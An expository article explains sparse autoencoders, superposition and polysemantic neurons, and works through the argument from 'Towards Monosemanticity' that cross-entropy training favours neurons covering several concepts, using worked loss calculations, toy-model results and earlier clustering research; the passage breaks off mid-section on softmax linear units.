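# Single-concept features from sparse autoencoders, and why cross-entropy training can favour neurons that mix concepts

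## Neurons, features and superposition

A sparse autoencoder is a small neural network that learns to rebuild the internal activity of a larger network from a few active units at a time. It is used in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to explain how neural networks compute their outputs. Researchers turned to it because many of the larger network's neurons respond to several seemingly unrelated concepts, which makes them hard to interpret. A sparse autoencoder's units seem more likely than those neurons to respond to a single concept.

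In *Towards Monosemanticity* (October 2023), Bricken, Templeton and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic applied sparse autoencoders to a small language model. They also argued that cross-entropy loss, the usual training objective of language models, favours neurons that cover several concepts, even in a network that cannot store concepts in overlapping directions. If they are right, redesigning the network will not produce single-concept neurons, and researchers will have to separate the concepts after training. It would still be unclear whether the network contained a definite list of those concepts before anyone separated them.

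### From neurons to next-token probabilities

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Most current models are transformers. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes the transformer's computation as a running sum. The model turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers), and every layer adds its output to that vector, which is called the residual stream. Each layer has an attention part, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and an MLP (multilayer perceptron), which works on one token position at a time. The neurons are the hidden units of the MLP.

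A neuron takes a weighted sum of the numbers in the residual stream and passes it through a fixed nonlinear function. In the simplest case that function is ReLU, which leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero. The resulting number is the neuron's activation, and the neuron "fires" when its activation is well above zero. The activation then scales an output vector that belongs to that neuron alone. With $x$ for the residual stream and $g$ for the nonlinear function, neuron $u$ has activation

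$$n_u = g(x \cdot w^{\text{in}}_u),$$

and the MLP adds $\sum_u n_u\, w^{\text{out}}_u$ to the residual stream. On any one token, then, a neuron's whole contribution is a single number times a fixed vector.

A layer's activation vector lists the activations of all its neurons in order. Anthropic's model had one layer with 512 neurons, so its activation vector is a point in a 512-dimensional space with one axis per neuron. A direction in this space is a fixed set of weights on the neurons, such as 0.6 on one neuron, 0.8 on another and 0 on the rest. To measure how far an activation vector extends along a direction, we multiply each neuron's activation by its weight and add up the results (the dot product). If those two neurons have activations of 5 and 10, the result is 3 + 8 = 11. A single neuron is also a direction, with a weight of 1 on that neuron and 0 on all the others.

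After the last layer, the model multiplies the residual stream by a final matrix, the unembedding, to get one score, called a logit, for each token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total, so logits of 2, 1 and 0 become probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. In a one-layer model, the neurons affect the logits almost directly. Each neuron makes some next tokens more likely and others less likely, roughly in proportion to its activation, which is one reason Bricken and colleagues chose such a small model.

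Training adjusts a model's weights to lower a loss. Cross-entropy loss is the average of minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct next token. A model that gives one correct token a probability of 0.5 and the next 0.25 has a cross-entropy of (0.69 + 1.39)/2 = 1.04 nats, the unit for natural logarithms. Mean squared error (MSE) is the average squared difference between predictions and targets. Predictions of 0.8 and 0.4 for targets of 1 and 0 give an MSE of (0.04 + 0.16)/2 = 0.10. Cross-entropy grows without limit as the probability of the correct token approaches zero, whereas the squared error on a probability cannot exceed 1. Language models train on cross-entropy, while sparse autoencoders train on MSE plus a penalty that keeps most units inactive. The 2023 argument depends on this difference.

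### Features and polysemantic neurons

A feature is a property of the input that a network is thought to represent, such as "this text is in Arabic script" or "this picture contains a dog's snout". In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) considered three definitions and found fault with each. The first counts any function of the input as a feature, which makes "cat plus car" as good a feature as "cat". The second counts only properties that people understand, which excludes any that a network has learned but people have not discovered. The third, which they adopted, counts properties to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron. They called this definition slightly circular. It also assumes that large enough networks stop mixing concepts, which is one of the points in dispute.

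Most research adds the assumption that features correspond to directions. The activation vector is then approximately a weighted sum,

$$x \approx b + \sum_i f_i\, d_i,$$

where $x$ now stands for the activation vector, $f_i$ is the strength of feature $i$ on this input, $d_i$ is its direction and $b$ is a constant. In the convenient case each $d_i$ lies along the axis of one neuron. That neuron responds to one concept and is monosemantic.

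Polysemantic neurons respond to several unrelated concepts. The best-known example is a neuron in the image classifier InceptionV1. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) reported that it responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. To see whether the three shared a visual trait, Olah and colleagues looked at synthetic images optimised to make the neuron fire. The images contained a cat's eyes and whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts, with no sign of a shared trait. Cammarata has since disputed the standard reading of this example in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. An example from language is a neuron in Anthropic's one-layer model that fires on academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests (the messages a browser sends to a server to request a page) and Korean text.

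Neurons that mix concepts make a computation hard to trace. Olah and colleagues pointed out that when a neuron with five meanings feeds another with five meanings, the single connection between them stands for 25 pairs of meanings, which nobody can examine separately.

However, whether a neuron is called polysemantic can depend on what one counts as a single concept, as Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) note in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*. A neuron that fires on "bank" in both the financial and the river sense covers two meanings but only one word. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) reports that most of the neurons shared between such senses encode the word form alone. It is harder to see how a shared word form could explain a neuron that fires on both Korean text and HTTP requests.

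### Superposition

Olah and colleagues used "superposition" to describe something they believed they had seen in InceptionV1: one layer had a neuron for cars, and the next layer spread the car feature over neurons that mainly detected dogs. Elhage and colleagues gave the term its present meaning, which is that a network represents more features than it has dimensions. A space of $n$ dimensions has at most $n$ mutually perpendicular directions, so any further features must take directions that overlap with others. But the number of *nearly* perpendicular directions grows exponentially with $n$. Using them causes interference, because a reading along one feature's direction also picks up a little of every overlapping feature that is present. If features are sparse, meaning that each is absent from most inputs, interference is rare enough to be worth tolerating.

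*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) works through the smallest case, two features in one dimension. Let each feature be present (1) or absent (0), independently, with probability $p$, and store the pair as the single number $h = f_1 - f_2$. A positive $h$ means the first feature is present, a negative $h$ means the second is, and zero means neither is. The scheme fails only when both are present, because they cancel to zero. With $p = 0.01$, that happens on one input in 10,000. A network that stored only the first feature and always took the second to be absent would be wrong on one input in 100. The decoder has to be nonlinear, for example a pair of ReLUs, because the best linear decoder recovers only half the variance of either feature, however rare the features are. Small networks learn arrangements of this kind when trained on sparse artificial data.

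Under the definition of superposition that Shi and colleagues adopt, feature directions overlap, but a single decoder can still recover each feature's value to a stated accuracy. Neither condition involves neurons, so superposition is different from polysemanticity. When a layer represents more features than it has neurons, some neurons must respond to more than one feature, so superposition leads to polysemantic neurons, although they can also arise without it.

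A layer with two units can represent two features along the directions $(1,1)/\sqrt{2}$ and $(1,-1)/\sqrt{2}$. The first unit's value is then $(f_1+f_2)/\sqrt{2}$ and the second's is $(f_1-f_2)/\sqrt{2}$, so both units respond to both features. Because the two directions are perpendicular, the dot product of the activations with the first direction still gives exactly $f_1$. The feature directions are simply rotated 45 degrees from the axes. In a purely linear network no axis is special, because the next layer can reverse any rotation of the activations and leave the output unchanged. In an MLP, a function like ReLU removes this freedom because it acts on each neuron separately. Elhage and colleagues call the result a privileged basis, and note that it encourages features to line up with neurons but does not guarantee that they will.

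A neuron can also merge concepts without superposition. If it fires equally strongly for concepts A and B, and no other neuron tells them apart, the network has one direction for both concepts rather than two overlapping ones. Bricken and colleagues trained models in which only one neuron could be active at a time, which rules out superposition, and found that individual neurons were still polysemantic, each covering several concepts. They explained this with a short calculation of cross-entropy loss. According to *Spectral Superposition* (2026), Lecomte and colleagues argued that polysemantic neurons can also form incidentally in networks with enough capacity to give every feature its own neuron.

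How to recover single-concept features depends on why a neuron is polysemantic. If the features are only rotated away from the neurons, they can be rotated back using no more directions than there are neurons. Features in superposition need more directions than that. If the layer has merged concepts completely, no method can separate them using its activations, which are the same whichever concept is present. Observing that a neuron is polysemantic does not show which of these explanations is correct. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, therefore treats superposition in large language models as a hypothesis still to be established, and adds that methods such as sparse autoencoders can find interpretable features even where there is no superposition.

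### Three claims that can come apart

Discussions of this work often conflate three claims. The first is that cross-entropy loss favours polysemantic neurons during training. The second is that sparse autoencoders recover features that each respond to a single concept. The third is that the network itself has a true feature basis, a unique set of directions from which its activations are built, regardless of the tool used to look for them.

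The claim about training could be correct even if the other two are wrong. If cross-entropy leads a layer to merge A and B completely, a sparse autoencoder receives identical activations for both and cannot separate them. The argument also doesn't need a true feature basis, because its concepts are kinds of context in the training text, each followed by a different token. These contexts would exist even if the network's activations had no unique decomposition.

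Sparse autoencoders could find single-concept features in a network whose neurons are mixed only by rotation, or in one whose neurons already represent single concepts, in which case the autoencoder would simply return the neurons. Finding such features would not make them unique. If activations are built from one direction for "French" and another for "legal text", an autoencoder might learn those two directions. It might equally learn three units, for French legal text, other French text, and legal text in other languages, where the first unit's direction is the sum of the original two. Both dictionaries reconstruct the activations perfectly, and every unit in both is easy to describe. The three-unit dictionary never needs more than one active unit at a time, so a penalty on activity would tend to favour it, even though the network in this example used the two original directions.

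That example also shows how a true feature basis could exist without the tool finding it. Shi and colleagues make the same distinction in general terms, noting that a decoder may read every feature's value correctly while the features' directions remain unidentified, and that identifying a direction does not establish how the network uses it. A true basis could also exist in a network with perfectly monosemantic neurons, one for each feature, contrary to the claim about training. The features in a true basis might not be concepts that a person would recognise, so an autoencoder could recover them exactly and still appear to have found mixtures.

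Bricken and colleagues argued for the claims about cross-entropy training and sparse autoencoders, but took no side on whether models are really composed of features or features are "just a convenient post-hoc description". They did find it suggestive that similar features appeared in two models trained from different random starting points, which is a different kind of evidence from a unit that responds specifically to Arabic script.

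## Why cross-entropy loss can reward a neuron that covers several concepts

Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic first hoped to prevent polysemantic neurons, rather than untangle them afterwards, by building language models that could not use superposition. They expected such models to predict text worse than ordinary ones, perhaps too badly for practical use, but to be much easier to study. But they gave up when they found polysemantic neurons even in their models where only one neuron was active at a time. They explained this result with a calculation that can be done by hand.

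### One neuron and four features

Suppose a model has one neuron, which is either on or off. Every input contains exactly one of four equally common features, A, B, C and D, and each feature is always followed by its own token. The model outputs one set of next-token probabilities when the neuron is on and another when it is off. With only two sets of probabilities, it cannot predict all four tokens with certainty.

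If the neuron never fires, the model's best prediction gives each token a probability of 1/4, for a loss of ln 4, or about 1.39 nats. If the neuron fires only on A, the model can predict A's token with certainty, so the loss on those inputs is zero. On the other three quarters of inputs, three tokens remain possible, each with a probability of 1/3, so the average loss over all inputs is (3/4) ln 3, or about 0.82. If the neuron fires on both A and B, two tokens remain possible whether it fires or not, so the loss on every input is ln 2, or about 0.69.

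The neuron that covers two features therefore gives the lower loss. A neuron for A alone makes a quarter of the predictions perfect, but on all other inputs it rules out only one of the four candidates. A neuron for A and B always rules out two of the four, although it never makes a prediction certain. This is not superposition, because the neuron's two states do not distinguish A from B.

Bricken and colleagues concluded from this reasoning and their training runs that models trained on cross-entropy loss will "generally prefer" to represent more features with polysemantic neurons rather than fewer with monosemantic ones. That is a broad conclusion to draw from an example with four features, all equally common and each with a different next token.

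### More features and more neurons

*Towards Monosemanticity* works out only the four-feature case. The general formula below is not in that paper, and neither are the other figures calculated from it, but they follow from the same assumptions. Let there be $n$ equally likely features, and let the neuron fire on a fraction $q$ of them. There are $qn$ candidate tokens when the neuron is on and $(1-q)n$ when it is off, so the loss is

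$$L = q\ln(qn) + (1-q)\ln\big((1-q)n\big) = \ln n - H(q),$$

where $H(q) = -q\ln q - (1-q)\ln(1-q)$ is the binary entropy. The first term, $\ln n$, is the loss without the neuron, and $H(q)$ is the amount by which the neuron reduces it. $H(q)$ is zero when the neuron is always on or always off, and it peaks at $\ln 2$ when $q$ is one half. However many features there are, the best neuron fires on half of them.

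With 100 features, the loss is 4.61 without the neuron. It falls to 4.55 if the neuron covers one feature, 4.51 if it covers two, 4.28 if it covers ten and 3.91 if it covers fifty. A single-feature neuron achieves only 8% of the possible reduction.

Many features of real text occur on fewer than one in 100 tokens. Arabic script, for example, makes up 0.13% of the tokens on which Bricken and colleagues trained their model. An on-off neuron that fired on exactly those tokens could lower the average loss by at most 0.01 nats, however well the script predicted the next token. That is about 1.4% of the maximum reduction from an on-off neuron that fires half the time.

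Breiman (1996), in *Some Properties of Splitting Criteria*, had already proved a more general version of this result for decision trees, which sort labelled examples by asking yes-or-no questions. An on-off neuron works like one such question, with next tokens as the labels. Breiman allowed the labels to have any frequencies. He showed that under the entropy criterion, which is equivalent to cross-entropy here, the best question keeps each label entirely on one side and makes the total probability on each side as close as possible to one half. The neuron should therefore fire on every occurrence of a feature or on none.

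Breiman was bothered that many questions were nearly as good as the best one. When he gave ten labels random frequencies, an average of about 40 groupings had a total probability between 0.49 and 0.51, and he called the choice among them "a bit arbitrary". With 100 equally common features, there are about $10^{29}$ ways to choose fifty of them, and all have exactly the same loss. Under these assumptions, the loss determines how much a neuron covers but not which features it covers, so a neuron that mixes academic citations with Korean text, like the one in Anthropic's model, would be unsurprising.

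Real networks don't seem to group features entirely at random, though. Gong et al. (2026), in *Signal in the Noise*, found that two small models shared patterns of interference between concepts. Interventions based on those patterns also had predictable effects on much larger models. We would have little reason to expect this if each network combined concepts arbitrarily.

The formula extends to networks in which exactly one of $m$ neurons fires on each input. Such a layer sorts the $n$ features into $m$ groups. If group $i$ contains $k_i$ features, the loss is $\sum_i (k_i/n)\ln k_i$, which is lowest when the groups are as equal in size as possible. With eight features and four neurons, four groups of two give a loss of ln 2, or 0.69. Giving three neurons one feature each and the fourth neuron the other five gives a loss of (5/8) ln 5, or 1.01. With six neurons, the best arrangement has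 four neurons that cover one feature each and two that cover a pair each, which gives a loss of 0.35. Eight neurons are needed for every neuron to cover a single feature without extra loss.

### Squared error

Bricken and colleagues blamed cross-entropy in particular, noting that models trained on mean squared error may reach the same loss with either kind of neuron. In the four-feature example, suppose the target is 1 for the correct token and 0 for every other token, and the loss is the sum of the squared errors over the tokens. If $k$ candidates remain and each gets a probability of $1/k$, the loss is $1 - 1/k$. A neuron for A alone gives a loss of zero on a quarter of the inputs and 2/3 on the rest, which averages to 1/2. A neuron for A and B gives a loss of 1/2 on every input, so the average loss is the same for both neurons.

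The tie holds for any number of equally common features. A group of $k$ features reduces the error by $1/k$ on each of its inputs, but those inputs are a fraction $k/n$ of the total, so every group reduces the average error by $1/n$, whatever its size. With $m$ non-empty groups, the error is $1 - m/n$. The eight-feature layer with four neurons therefore has an error of 0.5 under either arrangement.

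When the features are not equally common, squared error can favour the single-concept neuron. Breiman also proved that the Gini criterion, which is the same as squared error in this setting, is always at its best when the most common label is alone on one side. The table compares the two losses for three sets of frequencies.

| Frequencies of A, B, C, D | Cross-entropy, neuron fires on A | Cross-entropy, neuron fires on A and B | Squared error, neuron fires on A | Squared error, neuron fires on A and B |
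|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/4, 1/4, 1/4, 1/4 | 0.82 | 0.69 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.4, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2 | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.40 | 0.47 |
| 1/2, 1/6, 1/6, 1/6 | 0.55 | 0.61 | 0.33 | 0.42 |

In the middle row, cross-entropy is the same for both neurons because each divides the inputs 40 to 60, while squared error is lower for the neuron that isolates the common feature. The choice of loss therefore matters in these small examples, as Bricken and colleagues said.

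It does not follow that squared error prevents polysemantic neurons in general. Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, analysed a squared-error model that had fewer neurons than features but was free to use superposition. They measured how much of a dimension the best solution gives to each feature, and found that it depends on the feature's importance $v$, meaning its weight in the target. The most important features get a whole dimension each and the least important get nothing. Features in between share dimensions if

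$$\frac{2\lambda}{k-1} < v < \lambda,$$

where $\lambda$ is a threshold that depends on how many dimensions are available, and $k$ is the kurtosis, a measure of how much a feature's variation comes from rare, large values. If $k$ is 3 or less, no feature satisfies the condition and none share. A feature that is present on one input in 100, always at the same strength but with a random sign, has a kurtosis of 100. Features of that kind share dimensions whenever their importance is between about 2% and 100% of the threshold. With rare features, then, sharing can pay under squared error as well, at least where the network can use superposition.

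The experimental evidence that monosemantic and polysemantic neurons tie under squared error is also less direct than it looks. In *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models*, Jermyn, Schiefer and Hubinger (2022) trained small networks to recover 512 features from 64 numbers. Runs with different learning rates reached the same loss with very different numbers of monosemantic neurons. In the run with the highest learning rate, 503 of the features had exactly one monosemantic neuron each. But these networks had 1,024 neurons, twice as many as there were features, so the result is weak evidence about what happens when neurons are scarce. In a variant of the task involving absolute values, the more monosemantic networks had lower loss. Bricken and colleagues later reported that the equal losses seemed to be specific to the chosen task.

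Sparse autoencoders train on squared error too, which Bricken and colleagues think avoids the problem they found with cross-entropy. But an autoencoder reconstructs activations rather than predicting next tokens, so the tie calculated here does not directly apply to it.

### Where the argument depends on its assumptions

Cross-entropy loss can reward a neuron for covering several features because there are fewer neurons than features. In the one-active-neuron setting, this incentive disappears once there are as many neurons as features. There is no agreed count of the features in natural text, but if each kind of context with its own typical continuation counts as one, a layer of 512 neurons certainly has too few.

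A network with plenty of neurons may still have polysemantic ones for reasons other than cross-entropy. In *Towards Combinatorial Interpretability of Neural Computation* (2025), networks learned codes that assigned features to overlapping sets of neurons, even when there were more neurons than features. The paper's explanation is that overlapping codes vastly outnumber codes that keep features apart, so training is more likely to end at one of them. Adding neurons until cross-entropy no longer favours sharing would therefore not guarantee single-concept neurons.

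The features also have to be fairly rare. If A occurs on half of all inputs and the other three features on a sixth each, firing on A alone divides the inputs in half. The single-concept neuron then has a lower cross-entropy loss than the mixed one, 0.55 compared with 0.61. But a neuron that fired on B, C and D but not A would have the same loss as the single-concept neuron, and most people would call it polysemantic. Few concepts occur on anywhere near half of the tokens in a large body of text, so this exception probably matters little for language models. It might matter more for a model trained on something narrow, such as a single programming language.

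Real neurons can have graded activations, which allow a much lower loss than on-off ones because the softmax can turn different activation levels into different predictions. For example, the activation $a$ could be 0, 1, 2 or 3 for features A, B, C and D, with their tokens numbered $t$ = 0 to 3 in the same order and token $t$ given a logit of $10ta - 5t^2$. A real neuron can produce these logits, since each is the activation times a fixed weight plus a constant. At an activation of 2, the logits are 0, 15, 20 and 15, so the correct token gets a probability of about 0.99. The average loss over the four features is about 0.01, compared with 0.69 for the best on-off neuron.

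So allowing graded activations increases the advantage of a shared neuron. Sharing also no longer means merging the features, because the network stores all four in one dimension while keeping them distinct, which counts as superposition. *Neurons Speak in Ranges* reports something similar in real language models, where different concepts activate the same neuron at distinct levels with little overlap. Bricken and colleagues' argument concerns the case where a neuron cannot separate concepts this way and sharing must lose information.

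Cross-entropy loss can also reward mixed neurons when several on-off neurons can fire together. Suppose one neuron fires on A and B and another fires on A and C. A then turns on both neurons, B only the first, C only the second, and D neither, so suitable output weights can bring the loss as close to zero as we like. If one neuron fires only on A and the other only on B, the network can't distinguish C from D, which leaves a loss of 0.35. The post *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* lists dense binary codes like this as one way neurons could be polysemantic without superposition, but expresses doubt that training would produce the extreme versions found in theoretical work. Allowing only one neuron to be active at a time rules out both these codes and superposition, but the loss can still reward a neuron that merges features.

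The assumption that features exclude one another is more of a problem for the argument. In real text, "French" and "legal text" can both apply to the same sentence. If each applies independently to half of all inputs, there are four equally common contexts: French legal text, other French text, other legal text and everything else. If each context has its own next token, then by the formula the best neuron fires on two of the four, for a loss of ln 2. This could be a neuron for French, a neuron for legal text, or a neuron that fires when exactly one of the two properties is present, which would look like a strange mixture. A neuron can therefore cover several contexts but only one concept, and when common concepts combine freely, a single-concept neuron can be as good as any. If each concept applies to only 1% of inputs, covering more would again reduce the loss further.

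### When concepts predict the same tokens

So far every feature has had its own next token, so merging any two features gives the same loss. Suppose instead that A and B are each followed by token x half the time and token y half the time, while C is always followed by z and D by w. The features are again equally common. If the neuron fires on A and B, the loss is ln 2 (0.69) on every input. If it fires on A and C, the model has to spread its prediction over x, y and z when the neuron fires, and the average loss rises to 1.04. A neuron that fires only on C gives an average loss of 0.82, which is higher than the loss from mixing A with B but lower than the loss from mixing A with C.

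Information theory gives the cost of any merger. Pereira, Tishby and Lee (1993), in *Distributional Clustering of English Words*, grouped nouns by the verbs that take them as objects. They used relative entropy to measure the information lost when a group's average distribution replaces a noun's own. Averaging that loss over two merged groups gives the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero if their predictions are identical. If the groups are equally common and have no predicted token in common, it reaches ln 2. As *Bottleneck strata for bounds on probabilities of causation* (2026) puts it in describing a standard clustering algorithm, the loss from a merger equals the merged probability mass times this divergence:

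$$\Delta L = (p_A + p_B)\, D_{\text{JS}}(A, B).$$

*Objective Classification of Galaxy Spectra using the Information Bottleneck Method* applies the same rule to sort galaxies by their spectra. At each step, the method merges the two classes that can be combined with the least loss of information about wavelength.

In the example, a model that kept all four features apart would still lose 0.35 nats, because nothing distinguishes x from y in advance. Merging A with B adds no loss and merging C with D adds half of ln 2, for a total of 0.69 nats. Merging A with C and B with D instead adds half of ln 2 twice, for a total of 1.04 nats. The cross-entropy argument therefore predicts both that concepts will share neurons and that, where predictions overlap, the concepts that share will be those with similar continuations.

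Minimising cross-entropy produced both tidy and untidy groups of words in a much older experiment on real text. At IBM, Brown, Della Pietra and colleagues (1992), in *Class-Based n-gram Models of Natural Language*, divided a vocabulary of 260,741 words into 1,000 classes. In their model, an earlier word affected the prediction only through its class, much as a layer with one active neuron passes on only which neuron is active. They wanted the classes that made 366 million words of training text most probable, which is the same as minimising cross-entropy. An exact search was impractical, so they gave each of the 1,000 most frequent words its own class, then added the other words one at a time, each time merging the two classes that could be combined with the least loss of information.

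The classes that Brown and colleagues found most interesting are coherent. One contains the days of the week, another the months, and another "that" with its misspellings "tha" and "theat". But several of the classes they chose at random are odd. One contains "little", "prima", "moment's", "tinker's" and "hornet's", and another contains "industry", "Arabia" and "addiction". Brown and colleagues thought it reasonable to treat "John" and "George" as equivalent, but less reasonable to treat "little" and "prima" that way.

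The formula may explain the odd classes. A rare word accounts for very little of the text, so putting it in the wrong class adds little to the cross-entropy, even if the words that follow it are unusual. Similar predictions should matter most when grouping common contexts, while rare ones could end up in almost any group. Using classes also raised the cross-entropy only slightly overall. On a separate body of text, the class model had a perplexity (the exponential of the cross-entropy) of 271, against 244 for a comparable model of individual words, which is a difference in cross-entropy of about 0.1 nats per word. Having more data for each class than for each word may have offset some of the harm from grouping.

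The experiment is only an analogy, because its classes contain words, while a neuron in a language model can respond to any property of the preceding text. Brown and colleagues also used the classes both to describe words and to predict them, so the words that usually came before a word affected which class it was assigned to.

Concepts that predict similar tokens are not necessarily related in the everyday sense, or vice versa. Bricken and colleagues found a neuron in their model that responds to a mixture of non-English languages and makes Russian and Korean tokens more likely. Languages are related concepts, but Russian and Korean share few next tokens, so overlapping predictions do not explain this neuron well. Bricken and colleagues explain it by the fact that languages almost never occur together, which makes them natural candidates for sharing a neuron by superposition.

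### What the argument assumes about "true features"

In the cross-entropy argument, the "true features" are kinds of context in the data. Elsewhere in *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken and colleagues conjecture that there is an idealised set of "true features" that dictionary learning (the family of methods that includes sparse autoencoders) would return if the dictionary were large enough. These two meanings conflict in the four-feature model. The neuron has only two states, so a dictionary of any size could find a unit for "A or B" but never one for A. Under the conjecture, "A or B" would be a true feature of this network, but the calculation treats it as a mixture of two. The cross-entropy argument therefore does not support the conjecture.

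Whether the neuron is polysemantic depends on how we choose the list of features. If A and B have the same continuations, "followed by x or y" is a single property of the text, and the only one that matters for predicting the next token. People may not have a word for it. A commenter on *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* imagines a researcher who knows little thermodynamics studying a direction that tracks entropy. The direction's activation rises both when a system warms up and when two gases mix, so the researcher mistakenly concludes that the direction is polysemantic.

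Counting two contexts as the same feature only if they have the same distribution of next tokens is one way to try to avoid relying on human vocabulary. But hardly any two contexts in real text match exactly, so the list of features would be nearly as long as the list of contexts. A shorter list requires merging contexts that are merely similar, and someone has to decide when to stop. Brown and colleagues noted that if the merging continues until one class is left, the order of the mergers forms a tree with individual words at the ends of the branches. A merger can lose information but never adds any. Brown and colleagues chose 1,000 classes, but the tree can be cut to give any number.

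## Experiments that train networks to have single-concept neurons

Calculations like these find the arrangement of neurons with the lowest loss, but training may settle on a different one. Researchers have therefore trained networks and checked which concepts each neuron responded to. Early experiments used toy models, in which the experimenter chooses the features and can test every neuron against them. Later experiments used language models, in which a person or another model has to judge what each neuron responds to.

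The four toy models described here all train on squared error, so they don't test the argument about cross-entropy. They do show several other ways neurons can become polysemantic.

### Dropping a feature, sharing a dimension or dedicating one

Elhage and colleagues built a toy model that compresses a list of feature values $x$ into a shorter list $h$ and then tries to rebuild the original:

$$h = Wx, \qquad x' = \text{ReLU}(W^{T}h + b).$$

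Each feature is absent (zero) with some fixed probability and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. The loss is the average of $\sum_i I_i (x_i - x'_i)^2$, where $I_i$ is the importance of feature $i$.

In one experiment, Elhage and colleagues gave a network five dimensions to represent 20 features, each 0.7 times as important as the one before. When every feature was always present, the network represented the five most important features in a dimension each and dropped the rest. As the researchers made the features rarer, the network stored more of them in overlapping directions, starting with the less important ones.

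With two features and one dimension, the network can drop one feature or store both in opposite directions, as in the earlier example of superposition. Suppose each feature is present with probability $p$, and the importances are 1 and $I$, with $I$ no greater than 1. Dropping the less important feature gives a loss of $I(p/3 - p^2/4)$. Storing both, with no bias, gives $(1+I)p^2/6$, because errors arise only when both features are present. Sharing the dimension is therefore better when

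$$p < \frac{4I}{2+5I}.$$

This formula is not in the paper, but it follows from the set-up. If the features are equally important, sharing the dimension is better whenever each feature is present on less than 57% of inputs. If one is a tenth as important as the other, the threshold falls to 16%. Elhage and colleagues also found abrupt switches between dropping a feature, sharing the dimension and dedicating it to one feature when they trained networks across a grid of importances and frequencies.

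In larger networks, features shared dimensions in surprisingly regular ways. With 400 equally important features and 30 dimensions, they formed opposite pairs in one dimension, triangles or pentagons in two, and tetrahedra in three. Elhage and colleagues thought there was a good chance that some of this regularity was peculiar to their toy model.

The hidden layer in these experiments is linear, so it has no neurons in the usual sense. Elhage and colleagues also trained a version with a ReLU on the hidden layer, with ten features and five neurons. As features became rarer, the neurons shifted from monosemantic to polysemantic. When each feature was present on 5% to 8% of inputs, all five neurons were polysemantic. At 4% or less, each feature had its own pair of neurons, so the ten features used all ten possible pairs.

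Scherlis and colleagues explained the three outcomes in terms of capacity, the fraction of a dimension that a feature gets. If $W_i$ is the direction that represents feature $i$, its capacity is

$$C_i = \frac{(W_i \cdot W_i)^2}{\sum_j (W_i \cdot W_j)^2}.$$

A feature has a capacity of 1 if its direction is perpendicular to all the others, and 1/2 if it shares a dimension with one equally strong feature that points the opposite way. The capacities cannot add up to more than the number of dimensions, so the features share a limited total.

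Their network has to compute $\sum_i v_i x_i^2$, where $v_i$ is a feature's importance, using neurons that each square a weighted sum of the inputs. Combining two of their equations gives the amount by which a little more capacity for a feature lowers the squared error, per unit of capacity:

$$2\left(\frac{(k-1)\,v}{(k-3)\,C + 2}\right)^2.$$

Here $k$ is the kurtosis, which is high for rare features. If $k$ is above 3, the benefit of adding capacity to a feature shrinks as its capacity grows. With a kurtosis of 100, the first small increment of capacity gives about 2,450 times the benefit of the last, so the network does best by giving many features a small share. If $k$ is below 3, the benefit grows instead, and the network does best by giving one feature a full dimension before starting on the next.

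With six features and three neurons, a feature that is at least 2.5 times as important as each of the other five gets a whole dimension to itself, no matter how rare the features are. This does not guarantee a monosemantic neuron, because the directions could still be rotated away from the neurons. Scherlis and colleagues set aside this separate cause of mixed neurons and, like Elhage and colleagues, studied what happens when a network has too few dimensions for its features.

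### When there are enough neurons

Jermyn and colleagues trained networks with more neurons than they needed, so a shortage of neurons could not explain why some runs ended with far more monosemantic neurons than others. The runs differed because training had reached different local minima, which are sets of weights that no small change would improve.

Each of the 512 features appeared in one input in 64, so an input contained about eight features. To test each neuron, Jermyn and colleagues presented the features one at a time. They called a neuron monosemantic if a single feature accounted for more than 99.9% of its summed responses.

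The monosemantic neurons had negative biases. A negative bias keeps a neuron from firing unless its input is fairly strong, which filters out interference from other features. Jermyn and colleagues therefore started the biases at about −1, low enough that no neuron fired, and let them drift slowly upwards until neurons began to fire. With this change, runs at every learning rate produced highly monosemantic networks, with slightly lower loss than before.

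About 64 neurons remained highly polysemantic even in these networks. They fired for most features and together adjusted the confidence of the output. The extra neurons also increased the compute needed to run the networks, and when Jermyn and colleagues tried to reduce it by imposing sparsity, the loss rose substantially.

Lecomte and colleagues found that neurons can also become polysemantic by chance. Their network rebuilds $n$ features using $m$ neurons, with $m$ at least as large as $n$:

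$$x' = \text{ReLU}(WW^{T}x).$$

The loss is squared error plus a penalty on the absolute size of the weights, and every input contains only one feature. The penalty shrinks all of a feature's weights at the same rate, while the error term makes each weight grow in proportion to its size. The largest weight therefore outgrows the others, and the feature ends up on a single neuron. The random initial weights largely determine which neuron.

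Two features have a 1 in $m$ chance of starting with their largest weights on the same neuron. Half the time, those weights have opposite signs, so one feature makes the neuron's value positive and the other makes it negative. The two features still produce distinct outputs, and the loss doesn't push them onto separate neurons. If the signs match, the features interfere and one of them moves to another neuron.

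There are about $n^2/2$ pairs among $n$ features, so we should expect about $n^2/4m$ shared neurons in a layer of $m$ neurons. For 256 features, that is 64 in a layer of 256 neurons and still four in a layer of 4,096, so adding neurons reduces accidental sharing only gradually. Lecomte and colleagues trained networks across this range, and the results fitted the formula fairly well.

The result depends on the two features never occurring together. If they did, they would cancel on the shared neuron, and the error would tend to push them onto separate neurons. Unrelated concepts do occur together in real text, though perhaps too rarely for this to matter much. Shi and colleagues note that random noise during training can preserve accidental sharing, just as a penalty can.

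### Sparse activations in language models

Before they published the cross-entropy argument, researchers at Anthropic had tried to make language models more interpretable by changing the function that neurons apply. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, replaced the usual function with

$$\text{SoLU}(x) = x \cdot \text{softmax}(x),$$

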